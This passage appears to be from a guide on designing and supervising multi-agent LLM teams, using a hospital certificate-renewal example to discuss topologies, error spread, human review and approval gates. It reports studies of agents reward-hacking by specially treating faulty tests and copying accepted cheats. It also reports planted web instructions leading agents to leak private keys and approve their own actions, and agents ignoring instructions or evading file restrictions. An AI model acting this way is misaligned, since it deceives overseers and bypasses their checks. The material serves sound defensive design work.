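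The loss may be much smaller in practice. He estimated C from 550 recorded searches that had returned only one result, by checking whether the agent's next turn mentioned it. A useless result that the agent sensibly ignored therefore counts as a loss. A worker's written report also differs from an agent's reaction to a search. The estimate of μ, which implies that about one assignment in sixteen goes astray, depends mainly on runs of one framework and is probably too pessimistic, because failing runs tend to involve more assignments.

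The extra layer helps because the manager reads less. An error in a worker's context disappears when the worker finishes, but an error in the manager's context stays for the rest of the job. If each item the manager reads is wrong with probability ε, its context stays free of errors with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ when it reads all N findings itself, and (1 − ε)^√N when it reads √N summaries. With 100 findings and an error rate of 2%, these probabilities are 13% and 82%.

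This comparison favours the star because it assumes a summary of ten findings is as likely to be wrong as a single finding. It also treats a single wrong item as ruinous, which He acknowledges is too harsh. Even with these assumptions, the best number of layers at the measured values was only two or three. At equal cost, a second layer delivered more findings than a single agent only once there were about 403 findings. The hospital's certificate job is far smaller than that, so loss of information is a reason to let one agent read both configurations, unless the administrator wants separate workers to restrict access.

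### Comparing a star with other designs at equal cost

Anthropic's 90.2% improvement may have come partly from using more tokens, and its result does not show how much. Kim and colleagues compared five architectures using the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. The architectures were a single agent, independent agents whose outputs the software joins, a star, a team in which all agents debate, and a star with extra links between workers. They tested 260 configurations across six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

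In Kim and colleagues' most quoted result, independent agents amplified errors in the execution records 17.2 times relative to a single agent, the debating team 7.8 times, and the star 4.4 times. They attribute the star's advantage to the manager, which checks the workers' reasoning before it combines the results. Agents omitted context they needed at a rate of 8.3% in the star, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% in the baseline.

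However, this amplification factor estimates, from tokens in the records, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many answers were wrong. The task-level measure divides a team's failure rate by a single agent's, and Kim and colleagues put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give similar ratios of about 1.0 for the star and 1.2 for independent agents. The single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, the star 53.7% and the independent agents 63.0%. On average, the star did better than uncoordinated agents and about as well as a single agent.

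The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Benchmark | Star, relative to a single agent | Independent agents, relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | −1.2% | −11% |
| Software engineering | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Sequential planning in Minecraft | −50.3% | −70.0% |

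In the financial tasks, one worker could read regulatory filings while others studied news and operations, and the manager combined the findings. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three turns. In the star, the manager assigned one worker to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and the system used up its budget on messages. The certificate job is closer to the Minecraft tasks, since most of its steps depend on the one before.

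Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict performance from the properties of the task, the LLM and the team. Its cross-validated R² was 0.373, so it leaves most of the variation unexplained. A simpler version with only the LLM's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. The error amplification factor had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658). The full model was better at ranking, and picked the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations.

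The most robust pattern was that teams add less when a single agent already does well. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents tended to make results worse. The strongest models in the experiment were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models exceed 45% on many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, improving accuracy is a weaker reason to use a star now than it was for those models.

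### Errors that start at the manager

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about stars. They gave the first agent in a team a plausible but outdated notice about a data source, and counted how many agents then repeated or relied on it. In both star frameworks they tested, LangGraph and CrewAI, every agent did. Some teams in the study included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

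Errors that started at the manager reached 100% of the agents in both LangGraph and CrewAI, compared with 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI for errors that started at a worker. Chataigner and colleagues found a similar difference between central and outer agents with biased answers.

This explains how both studies can be right. Kim and colleagues measured ordinary work, in which many errors begin with workers and have to get past the manager. The factor (1 − d) in the formula reduces these errors. Xie and colleagues' most damaging errors, which correspond to m, began with the manager and reached the workers unchecked. If the hospital's reading worker gives the wrong file location for one server, the manager may detect the conflict with the other report. But when the error is the manager's own, such as treating the old certificate as valid for another year, every worker receives it as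 part of its assignment. The two studies also measured different things, since an agent can repeat a false statement without failing its task.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model from the study of epidemics. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts a false claim from a neighbour in one round, and δ the rate at which agents drop it (a different quantity from He's δ). A small error grows at first if

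βρ(A) > δ

where A is the table of links between agents and ρ(A) is its largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the network feeds messages back to its members. For a star with w workers, ρ(A) is √w, and for a full mesh of m agents it is m − 1. With nine agents, these are about 2.8 and 8. For the same β and δ, a false claim therefore grows more easily in the mesh.

Fitting the model to a star of five agents gave a β of 0.67 and a δ of zero, so nothing slowed the spread. But the agents were passing on a meaningless codeword, which they had no reason to reject. The fit therefore shows how quickly a star distributes a message, but little about how well a manager corrects a real mistake.

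Xie and colleagues' remedy is software that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It returns contradicted claims to the sender and can send uncertain ones for verification. In tests with planted false claims, the strictest setting kept the planted claim out of the final result in 94% of runs. A lighter setting, which fully verified uncertain claims only when they came from agents in central roles, achieved 93% with about half as many tokens per usable result. In LangGraph, the star topology tested, the lighter setting's results ranged from 77% to 96%. When Xie and colleagues kept the screening but removed the step that holds back rejected claims, the success rate fell to 3%, about the same as with no protection. As in Wang and colleagues' failed runs, detecting errors did little good when nothing then stopped them.

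### The manager as a bottleneck

All the reports in a star go to one agent, which limits how large the team can usefully become. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the star took an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. They also varied the number of agents from one to nine with two Gemini models. With the stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the star's gains diminished beyond five agents. Kim and colleagues suggest that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four agents. That limit comes from a curve fitted across several topologies, so it is only a rough guide for stars.

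Stronger workers may help more than a stronger manager. On the web research benchmark, teams with strong workers and a weak manager did better than teams with weak workers and a strong manager, in all three model families. Pairing an expensive manager with cheap workers, as Anthropic began to recommend in 2026, may therefore save money but lose some accuracy. This result comes from a single benchmark, and all the models compared are now old.

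The manager is also the only route between workers, so a message that fails to arrive can stop the job. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) introduced communication faults into teams with different topologies. A flat team still completed 53.0% of its tasks, while a hierarchical team completed 3.2%. The flat team had an extra branch that could carry the evidence when another message was lost, but its advantage was small when the fault occurred before the evidence reached that branch. The hierarchy tested may differ from a simple star, but a star also lacks alternative routes. A manager can partly compensate by listing the reports it expects and asking again for any that are missing.

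Developers can reduce the manager's load by adding a layer of leads, each with its own workers. In Krishnamaneni and Kurni's voting model, three leads with three workers each reduce the messages that reach the top from nine to three. But if each lead reports only its group's majority, the manager can accept a draft that most workers did not approve. For example, if two workers approve in each of the first two groups and none in the third, the manager sees two approvals out of three and accepts, although only four of the nine workers approved. Reporting only majorities gives a different verdict from a count of all nine votes in 54 of the 512 possible combinations. Reporting the number of approvals instead avoids the problem with almost no extra communication.

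### When workers copy accepted cheating

The errors described so far are unintentional, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on deliberate rule-breaking, with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade special treatment of the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent was counted as cheating if it gave the faulty test special treatment to make it pass.

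Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

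Vaid did not test a star, so its effect on this behaviour has to be inferred. In a strict star, workers have no common record and see a teammate's cheat only if the manager passes it on, which should slow the spread of cheating. One of the experiments gives this some support. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

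The star also gives the manager's decisions more influence. If the hospital's manager accepts a draft that passes an automatic test but breaks one of the administrator's rules, and sends it to the next worker as an example, that worker sees both the violation and the approval. A shared folder could have the same effect without any message from the manager. The wording of an assignment may matter too. In one experiment where agents saw no example, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this.

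Timing also matters, because an honest agent's warning in the team chat left 20% of agents cheating when the cheat had no label, but 82% when the system had already accepted it. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes tests the agents can't see. In a star, the manager could also keep rejected work out of later assignments. That might prevent much of the copying that continued after a rejection, but Vaid leaves removing rejected cheats from the shared record to future research.

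## The human as a member of the team

A manager agent sends questions and steps to the person through a user proxy, as it sends assignments to its workers. In Magentic-UI, the manager's list of agents includes the user alongside the workers that browse, write code and handle files. The manager can assign the user a step of the plan, and the software passes on what the user types as a message from the user proxy.

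### How the description controls interruptions

The manager has a written description of the user, as it does of each worker. According to the description, the user set the original task, shares the browsing worker's browser and can't write or run code. The description gives two reasons to contact the user: the task needs clarifying, or the team is stuck, for instance at a web page that asks visitors to prove they are human. It also includes an instruction to follow before asking for help: "Make sure to do your best to complete the task with other agents".

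Mozannar and colleagues treat this text as a setting that controls how often the manager interrupts. They chose the wording through informal testing because they had no data on when best to interrupt someone.

Suppose four things happen during the hospital's certificate job. The reading worker finds two certificates when the task mentions one. A server refuses a connection but accepts the next attempt. The writing worker can choose between two file formats that would both work. Finally, the deploying worker needs a login code that only the administrator has. Different instructions in the administrator's description would lead to different numbers of questions:

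| Instruction to the manager | Events it should ask about | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only when no other agent can do the step | Login code | 1 |
| Ask when the task is unclear or the team is stuck (close to Magentic-UI's rule) | Two certificates, login code | 2 |
| Ask about every choice that the task leaves open | Two certificates, file format, login code | 3 |
| Ask about anything unexpected | All four | 4 |

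The first instruction causes the fewest interruptions, but the manager has to guess which certificate to replace. The counts also assume a careful manager. The manager is a language model interpreting a sentence, and no software makes it ask. The description of the user has to be accurate too. If the hospital kept Magentic-UI's statement that the user can't run code, the manager might never ask the administrator to run a command that the deploying worker lacks permission for.

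### A user proxy without a user

The original user proxy, in AutoGen, could also act without a person. Wu and colleagues designed it to ask for human input, run code that another agent had written, or both. When the other agent sends a message, the proxy normally replies with what the person types. If the person types nothing, the proxy runs any code in the message and replies with the result.

AutoGen's tutorial describes three settings for human input:

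- With NEVER, the agent never asks a person. It replies automatically until a stopping condition ends the conversation.
- With TERMINATE, the default for AutoGen's general-purpose agent, it asks only when a stopping condition is met, such as a limit on automatic replies in a row. If the person replies, the conversation continues and the count starts again.
- With ALWAYS, it asks every time. The person can reply, end the conversation, or skip and let the automatic reply go ahead.

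Wu and colleagues used both extremes on mathematics problems. One version of their system solved problems with no human input. For harder problems, they set the proxy to ALWAYS so that a person could give hints. Both versions had a user proxy, so including one in a system's design doesn't show that anyone is supervising. Even with ALWAYS, a message from the hospital's user proxy could be the administrator's decision or an automatic reply sent after the administrator skipped giving input, so a useful log would record which it was.

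In a later version of AutoGen, the team decides when to call the user proxy, which collects feedback from the person. Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop* warns that the call blocks the whole team until the person answers, and that developers can't save or resume the team while it waits. It therefore recommends the proxy only for short exchanges, such as a click on an approval button. If the answer will take longer, the team can end its run, save its state and resume when the answer arrives. That would suit the hospital if the manager had a question after the administrator had gone home.

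### What the person can do and what it costs

Apart from approving single actions, Magentic-UI gives the user five ways to take part. At the hospital they would look like this:

| Form of involvement | What the administrator sees | What they can change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a clarifying question | A question from the manager, before planning or during the work | The goal, or a fact the team is missing | Recalling the context while the team waits |
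| Editing and accepting the plan | A list of steps, each with the agent responsible | The content, order and assignment of steps | Reading the plan, and rereading it after each revision |
| Interrupting | Live updates and the team's browser | The current step or the ones after it | Watching closely enough to notice a problem |
| Taking over a step | The team's browser, under their own control | The page itself | Doing the work, then telling the team what changed |
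| Checking the final answer | The answer, any files and the record of actions | Whether to accept it, ask about it or request more work | Reconstructing how the team reached it |

Mozannar and colleagues observed 12 people using these features in hour-long sessions. All had some familiarity with AI agents, but none had used Magentic-UI. The participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family's visits to an aquarium. They rated the system 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Nine found it easy to use, but only five wanted to use it often. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure time saved, so it is best read as evidence of where people had trouble.

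Five participants wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague, and two of the five wanted the questions together instead of spread over the session. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes a team leader who coached his agents to batch their questions, repeat the key context and limit how many things a person sees at once. The hospital's manager agent could ask in one message which certificate to replace, when the site must stay up and whether it may restart the servers.

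A human can prevent an error by editing the plan before any worker acts on it. In the first step of the hospital's plan, the reading worker has to find the certificate and report where "the server" keeps it. An administrator who knows that the booking site runs on two servers could change this to "find the certificate on both servers" and add drafting and deployment steps for the second, so that the workers don't have to discover it by luck.

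In the previous section's calculation, with a 5% chance of a wrong plan and a manager that catches three quarters of worker errors, the job failed about 14% of the time. If the administrator corrects four out of five wrong plans during such a review, the failure rate would fall to about 10.5%. This assumes that the administrator knows which servers exist.

The user also has to check that the edit took effect. In Magentic-UI, the manager updates the plan using the user's edits and comments, and the user reviews each new version until they accept one. Seven participants edited plans before the work began, usually to add their own preferences. Three participants complained that the system had not followed their changes. Three, including one of those who complained, found it excessive to have to approve the new plan after asking for a change. However, that second approval lets the user check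 whether the manager understood the request. An accepted plan doesn't strictly limit the agents, since Mozannar and colleagues often saw them do more in a step than its description called for.

Other systems offer a narrower choice. In Microsoft's current framework for teams modelled on Magentic-One, the reviewer either approves the plan or sends written feedback, which the manager uses to replan. Plan review is off by default in Python and on by default in .NET.

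Interrupting and taking over are for problems that appear once the work has started. Participants used them when the system was slow or seemed to be making a mistake, such as searching a blog for hotels. Ten tried to change the plan mid-task, with mixed success. They often noticed an error only after the system had moved on, and four asked for a way to correct a finished step and rerun the task from there. If the hospital's administrator saw during deployment that the reading worker had used last year's server list, they would want to return to that step and keep any later work that was still valid.

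Participants differed most in how they did the final check. One went through the code and every screenshot, while another only glanced at the results. Three trusted an answer even though they doubted how the system had reached it. One of them saw it taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site and accepted the result anyway. The low stakes of a laboratory task may have encouraged this, but these cases still show that people can notice a problem in the process and not act on it.

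### Tests with simulated users

Mozannar and colleagues also measured how much a user's help improves results, using a language model to play the user. The team ran on GPT-4o and answered 162 GAIA questions. One simulated user ran on o4-mini, a stronger model. Another ran on GPT-4o but had the human-written solution steps that come with each question, and was prompted to guide the team without revealing the answer. Each could comment on the plan, help when the manager asked, and supply an answer if the team produced none.

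| Simulated user | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the manager asked for help | Requests per question when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | None | None |
| Stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Same model with solution steps | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

The informed user raised accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, although the manager rarely asked for help. Even if every request had corrected a wrong answer, requests would account for only about 10 of those points. Most of the rest probably came from the user's comments on the plan and from the user's own final answers, which the system relied on in 18% of tasks. The published results don't separate these two effects. The user also revealed the answer in about 6% of the tasks that the team answered itself.

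The result for the stronger model may be weak evidence about collaboration. With no user and its own agents running on o4-mini, Magentic-UI scored 42.5% on a different set of GAIA questions. Replacing the team's model might therefore have helped about as much as letting the team consult a stronger model.

A simulated user can't show how much time and effort a person would spend helping, because it answers at once, reads every plan in full and doesn't tire or lose its place when it switches between tasks. Mozannar and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in without being asked. But a real user may also be away, misread the plan or, like the hospital's administrator, have no answer key. The experiment is better evidence that a team can use good information than that a typical user will supply it.

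### When supervising the process is worth the cost

A person who checks only the final result spends less time on supervision but finds mistakes late. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared this with checks during the work. They had noticed that people dealing with an agent's mistake usually confirm that something is wrong, look for the first faulty step, explain the correction and wait while the agent redoes the work from there. Their model adds up the time for each part. If the person has verified everything up to step i and next checks after step j, the expected cost of that stretch is

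C(i, j) = c + Σ P(m) × [(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)r]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and P(m) is the probability that the first error is at step m. A check takes c minutes, inspecting one step takes d, explaining the correction takes f, and redoing one step takes r. The full model adds the cost of the remaining steps and works backwards from the end to find the cheapest places for checks.

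Suppose the hospital's job has eight steps. A check takes 1 minute, inspecting a step takes 1, explaining a correction takes 2 and redoing a step takes 5. If repeated steps always succeed, the expected minutes are:

| Chance of error per step | One check at the end | Checks after steps 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| 1% | 3.26 | 3.34 |

The extra check saves time when errors are common, but at a 1% error rate it takes slightly more time than it saves. As agents become more reliable, saving time becomes a weaker reason for checks during the work. This calculation doesn't count harm, so a check just before deployment may be worthwhile at any error rate, because a bad certificate would affect patients. Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest that future systems could require a check for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

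In their experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks placed by the model and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The saving was about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, while late errors took 4.5% longer to deal with. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks. The comparison used tasks with a planted error, so the average saving would be smaller for an agent that often makes no errors. Each task also had a single agent, whose steps are easier to follow than those of several workers.

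*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies how people supervise a team with a central planner. The prototype, AMBIPOM, draws the plan as a graph in which each box is a subtask and each arrow shows where a subtask's output goes. The user can edit the graph by hand, send feedback on the whole plan or a selected part, and have the model split or merge steps. Thirteen people from an industrial research lab each repaired eight flawed plans, four with the full prototype and four with a simpler version that allowed only basic manual edits and feedback on the whole plan.

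The richer tools felt easier but didn't produce better plans. Participants rated the mental effort of editing the graph at 3.9 out of 7 with the full prototype and 4.4 with the simpler one. They got 33 of 52 final answers right with the full prototype and 37 of 52 with the simpler one, a difference too small to show that the extra tools did harm. He and colleagues conclude that the hard part is checking that an edit fits the rest of the plan. The study had no group that checked only the outcome, so it can't show whether supervising the process was worth the effort.

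Participants weighed effort against control and the risk of damaging the plan. Editing by hand was predictable but slow. Giving feedback on the whole plan was easy, but one person compared it to rolling dice, because the model might rewrite parts that were already right. Participants checked intermediate results early in the sessions, but as they tired, they often accepted answers just because they looked plausible.

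A separate test of the planning model suggests that the concern about full rewrites was partly misplaced. He and colleagues damaged correct plans in known ways and gave the model written instructions for repairing them. On mathematics problems, repaired plans led to the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, and 55% when it saw and rewrote only the selected part. When the repair was to add a missing step, the figures were 86% and 13%. For each type of repair, full rewrites changed an average of at most 2.7% of the steps that should have stayed the same.

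The hospital's plan is missing steps for the second server. If the administrator selects only the deployment step and writes "do the second server too", a planner that receives only that step and the comment may not add the drafting step that the second deployment needs. The administrator would do better to give feedback on the whole plan and then check the parts that should not have changed.

Newer planners also make fewer errors for a reviewer to find. When He and colleagues asked three models for 200 plans each, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and 16 more that the software couldn't read, GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced 5. Most of the faults were in how the steps connected. A better model can avoid those by itself, but it can't account for a server that is missing from its sources. As planners improve, a reviewer's time is probably better spent on missing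 facts and unstated preferences than on the plan's logic.

Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, proposes a way to do this without reading every step. The person first agrees on goals with the manager, and the steps stay hidden unless the person wants to inspect them. The software attaches a test to each goal and scores progress as

S = (hard constraints met ÷ all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met ÷ all soft constraints)

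where λ sets the weight of the soft constraints. For the hospital, the hard constraints might be a valid certificate on both servers and no interruption during clinic hours, and finishing today might be a soft one. With λ at 0.6, a team that finished today but updated only one server would score 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. A team that met both hard constraints but finished tomorrow would score 1.0. The score alone can therefore rank a failed job above a successful one, so the administrator also needs the separate indicator that OrchVis gives of whether each goal has been achieved.

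When goals conflict, OrchVis shows which workers are involved and suggests repairs with their predicted risk and cost. It pauses only the affected work. If the second server needed a restart during clinic hours, its deployment would wait for the administrator while the first server's went ahead. The person would examine the process only where a test had found a problem, which saves attention but makes the tests crucial. Like a manager's checks against its plan, these tests can't reveal a server missing from the agreed goals. OrchVis is so far only a design, and Zhou plans user studies of how well it supports oversight.

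## How an action is held for approval

An accepted plan leaves many details open. The hospital's administrator may have approved the step "install the certificate" without knowing which file the deploying worker will install, on which server or at what time. With action approval, the administrator approves those details just before the action takes effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 products ask for approval while the agent works, but only five of the 59 papers studied this control.

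Wang, Li and Tian take the popularity of approval as evidence that people are more reliable than a second model that checks each action against the user's request. None of the 21 products used such a model. But adoption doesn't measure reliability, and companies may also favour approval because it is easy to build. The gap between research and products also varies by control. Written rules for agents were the most studied control, with 13 papers, and appear in 14 of the products.

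### One deployment, step by step

Suppose the deploying worker is ready to install the new certificate on the hospital's first server. The action goes through five steps:

1. The worker proposes the action. Its model writes a tool call that names the installation tool, the server, the certificate file and the time. Nothing has run yet.
2. The gate classifies the call. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes a policy that lists each tool and the decisions a person may make about it. A developer can add conditions, so that an installation on a test server runs at once and one on a live server waits.
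3. The run pauses. In OpenAI's tools, the software records an interruption in place of running the action, and saves the state of the run.
4. The administrator sees a request that describes the action.
5. The administrator decides, and the software continues the same run from the saved state.

LangChain allows four decisions, and each sends something different back to the worker's model:

| Decision | What runs | What the worker's model receives |
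|---|---|---|
| Approve | The action as proposed | The tool's normal result |
| Edit | The action with the administrator's changes | The result, with a note that a person replaced the original call |
| Reject | Nothing | The refusal, with a reason if the administrator gives one |
| Respond | Nothing | The administrator's message, as if it were the tool's result |

The last option is for tools that ask the person a question. If the administrator used it to answer the installation request with "not until tonight", the worker's model would treat the message as a successful result and might report that the certificate was in place. LangChain advises keeping edits small, because after a large change the model may re-evaluate its approach and run the tool again.

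After a refusal, the explanation goes to the model that made the call, which in a star is usually the worker's. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, likewise returns an error message that explains the rejection. The manager has a separate conversation, so it may learn of the refusal only from the worker's report. If the worker reports "installation failed", the manager may assign the same step again, and the administrator will get the same request. If the worker reports "the administrator refused because the clinic is open until six", the manager can reschedule. A developer could avoid depending on the worker's wording by having the software copy each decision and its reason into the manager's ledger.

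When Magentic-UI holds an action for approval, the user can only approve or refuse it. Four of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI asked for a third option that would help them change the plan while it was running.

### Where the gate sits

The simplest approval gate is a sentence in the manager's instructions, such as "always ask the administrator before deploying". It works only if the manager follows it, and in a star topology the manager may also have to pass it on to the worker that deploys.

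*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how such instructions fail. It analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing their access to files. In 56 of the reports, the model did not follow a user's instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 cases, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its context when the software condensed a long conversation (some reports involved both). A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one that is no longer in its context. Wang, Li and Tian add that malicious text can mislead the model that is supposed to interpret the rule.

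Software can enforce the gate instead. OpenAI's tools let a developer require approval when the manager calls a worker, when the worker calls one of its own tools, or both. With a gate at the manager, the administrator approves an assignment such as "install the certificate on both servers". That takes one decision, but the approval covers the worker's actions before the worker has chosen the file or the commands.

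When the approval gate is on the worker's tool, the administrator approves the exact tool call. The gate doesn't depend on the manager's instructions or on any model's memory. The administrator also keeps a single point of contact, because OpenAI's software passes a worker's request up to the outermost run, where the administrator can answer it.

Even this gate protects only the tools the developer attaches it to. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, the restrictions on an agent's file tools did not apply to its general tool for running commands. In 52, a filter checked the wording of a command and missed its effect. If the hospital's deploying worker has a general command tool besides its installation tool, the developer should remove the command tool or put a gate on it too.

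Zhong and colleagues' remedy, YoloFS, enforces its rules in the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files, so the rules apply whichever command an agent uses. It holds all changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, and the agent can't accept them itself. The user has to decide in advance only about access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key.

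In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS matched the ordinary set-up's 99% success rate with fewer interruptions. The hospital could stage the writing worker's drafts this way, but restarting a live server would still need approval beforehand because it can't be staged.

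The agents must also have no access to the page where the administrator approves requests. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI in 24 adversarial scenarios, including web pages with planted instructions, and none of the attacks succeeded against the default settings. When they switched the protections off in a development version, planted instructions led the agents to disclose private keys and even to approve their own actions. The protections included isolated containers, a separate browser and the approval gate, so the tests can't show how much the gate contributed.

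### While the request waits

Whether the other workers continue depends on the software. Magentic-UI's manager instructs one agent at a time, so the whole team waits. In LangChain and OpenRouter, actions that need no approval run immediately, even if the model proposed them alongside one that is on hold. This saves time but can change the order of events. If the deploying worker proposes installing a certificate and checking the expiry date in the same turn, the check runs before the installation is approved and reports the old certificate's date.

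When several actions are waiting, LangChain by default puts them in one request and takes the answers as a list in the same order. If the hospital's approval page mixed up that order, a refusal meant for one server could apply to the other. For new agents, LangChain recommends a newer mode that gives each action its own request and identifier. This mode also includes the note that tells the model about an edit.

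Because the gate saves the state of the run, a request can wait much longer than a question sent through AutoGen's user proxy. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from the web hosting company Cloudflare, describes approvals that can wait for months without keeping an agent running. LangChain tells developers to keep the saved state in a database in production and in memory only for tests. If the hospital's software restarted overnight, a request held only in memory would be lost.

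Whether an action needs approval can also change during the wait, because LangChain evaluates any condition in the policy again when a run resumes. If the condition no longer requires approval, the action runs and the person's answer has no effect, even if it was a refusal. A developer at the hospital should avoid conditions that depend on the time of day, because an installation the administrator refused at 5:55 could go ahead if the run resumed at 6:05.

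Requests also need a time limit. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists approval without a timeout as a common mistake, because work stalls whenever the reviewer is away. After the limit, the software can notify a second reviewer or a manager, or fall back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. In Cloudflare's example, the reviewer gets a reminder after 4 hours, the request goes to a manager after 24 hours, and it expires after 7 days.

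The hospital's certificate expires in a few days, so neither a 7-day limit nor blocking by default would be suitable. The developer should base the limit on the certificate's expiry date and make sure that an unanswered request goes to someone else with the authority to decide.

### Which actions to hold

Magentic-UI's gate, which Mozannar and colleagues call an action guard, relies on developers to label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The software always requests approval for the first type and never for the last. If an action is possibly irreversible, the software sends the proposed action and the task history to a judge, a language model with its own instructions.

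The judge must require approval if it is unsure or if the answer to any of four questions is yes. Could the action affect the user's safety or security? Could it cause changes that are permanent or hard to undo? Does it affect privacy, data integrity or the state of an important system? Could it significantly affect other people or organisations? The judge replies only "yes" or "no", so the person gets no explanation of why the software is asking.

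The examples in the judge's instructions are ambiguous about creating files. They list code that creates unapproved files as needing approval, but they also list creating files as not needing it. When the hospital's writing worker saves a draft, the judge would have to decide whether the accepted plan already covers that file.

AWS recommends fixed risk tiers. As a baseline, reading needs no approval, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and a higher-risk action, such as deleting data, moving money or contacting someone outside the organisation, needs a stricter procedure that may involve several reviewers. The rules can also take account of circumstances such as the time of day or a recent anomaly. A developer at the hospital might apply the two methods like this:

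| Action | Magentic-UI's method | AWS's tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Read the configuration | Runs | Runs |
| Save a draft | The judge decides | One reviewer |
| Install the certificate on a live server | Asks the administrator | One reviewer or more, depending on how the hospital rates the risk |
| Cancel the old certificate with its issuer | Asks the administrator | Stricter approval, perhaps by two people |

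AWS advises against letting a language model make the final classification if it reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because that material could lead it to classify a dangerous action as harmless. Fixed rules avoid this problem, but they can't use much context. For example, Wang, Li and Tian note that whether it is safe to delete all temporary files in a project depends on how the user works. As a compromise, AWS suggests letting a model contribute to the classification and having fixed rules check the result. Some systems go further and let a classifier decide on many actions in place of a person.

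How serious an action is matters, as well as whether it can be undone. Six of the 12 participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Four specifically wanted to approve payments, and two wanted more requests than necessary so that no important decision would go ahead without their approval. Magentic-UI can accommodate some of these differences, because users can set it to ask before every action, or they can list the websites it may visit without asking.

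A person can also approve a kind of action once and let later actions of that kind go through. AWS accepts such standing permissions for routine work if each is limited to a specific command, kind of setting or resource, and someone can review and withdraw it. Wang, Li and Tian warn that clicking "always allow" tends to widen an agent's permissions over time, and nothing narrows them again. The hospital's administrator might safely give the deploying worker standing permission to reload a test server's configuration, but not for all deployments.

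### Confirming an action or taking it over

AWS's tools for building agents offer two ways to involve a person, which *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* (2025) illustrates with an assistant that books employees' time off. With user confirmation, the employee sees the action and its settings and answers yes or no, and the agent carries out the action if the answer is yes. With return of control, the agent prepares the action but hands it to the surrounding application, which shows the employee an editable form and executes the final version itself.

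The second method allows corrections. An employee who sees that the requested leave starts on a Sunday can change the date and submit the form instead of refusing the request and explaining the mistake to the agent. But an edit can invalidate a check the agent has already made. In AWS's example, the agent confirms that the employee has enough leave for a 3-day request, and the employee then changes it to 100 days. Only the application can catch this, because the agent will not check the request again.

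For the hospital's installation, user confirmation would let the administrator accept or refuse a start at 2 p.m. Return of control would let them change the time to 11 p.m. and have the hospital's own software run the installation. If they typed 11 a.m. by mistake, that software would have to enforce the rule about clinic hours. Return of control takes more work because the developer has to build the form and the code that runs the action. In AWS's agent tools, it also applies to a whole group of actions, so harmless actions are best kept in a separate group.

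### What the request should show

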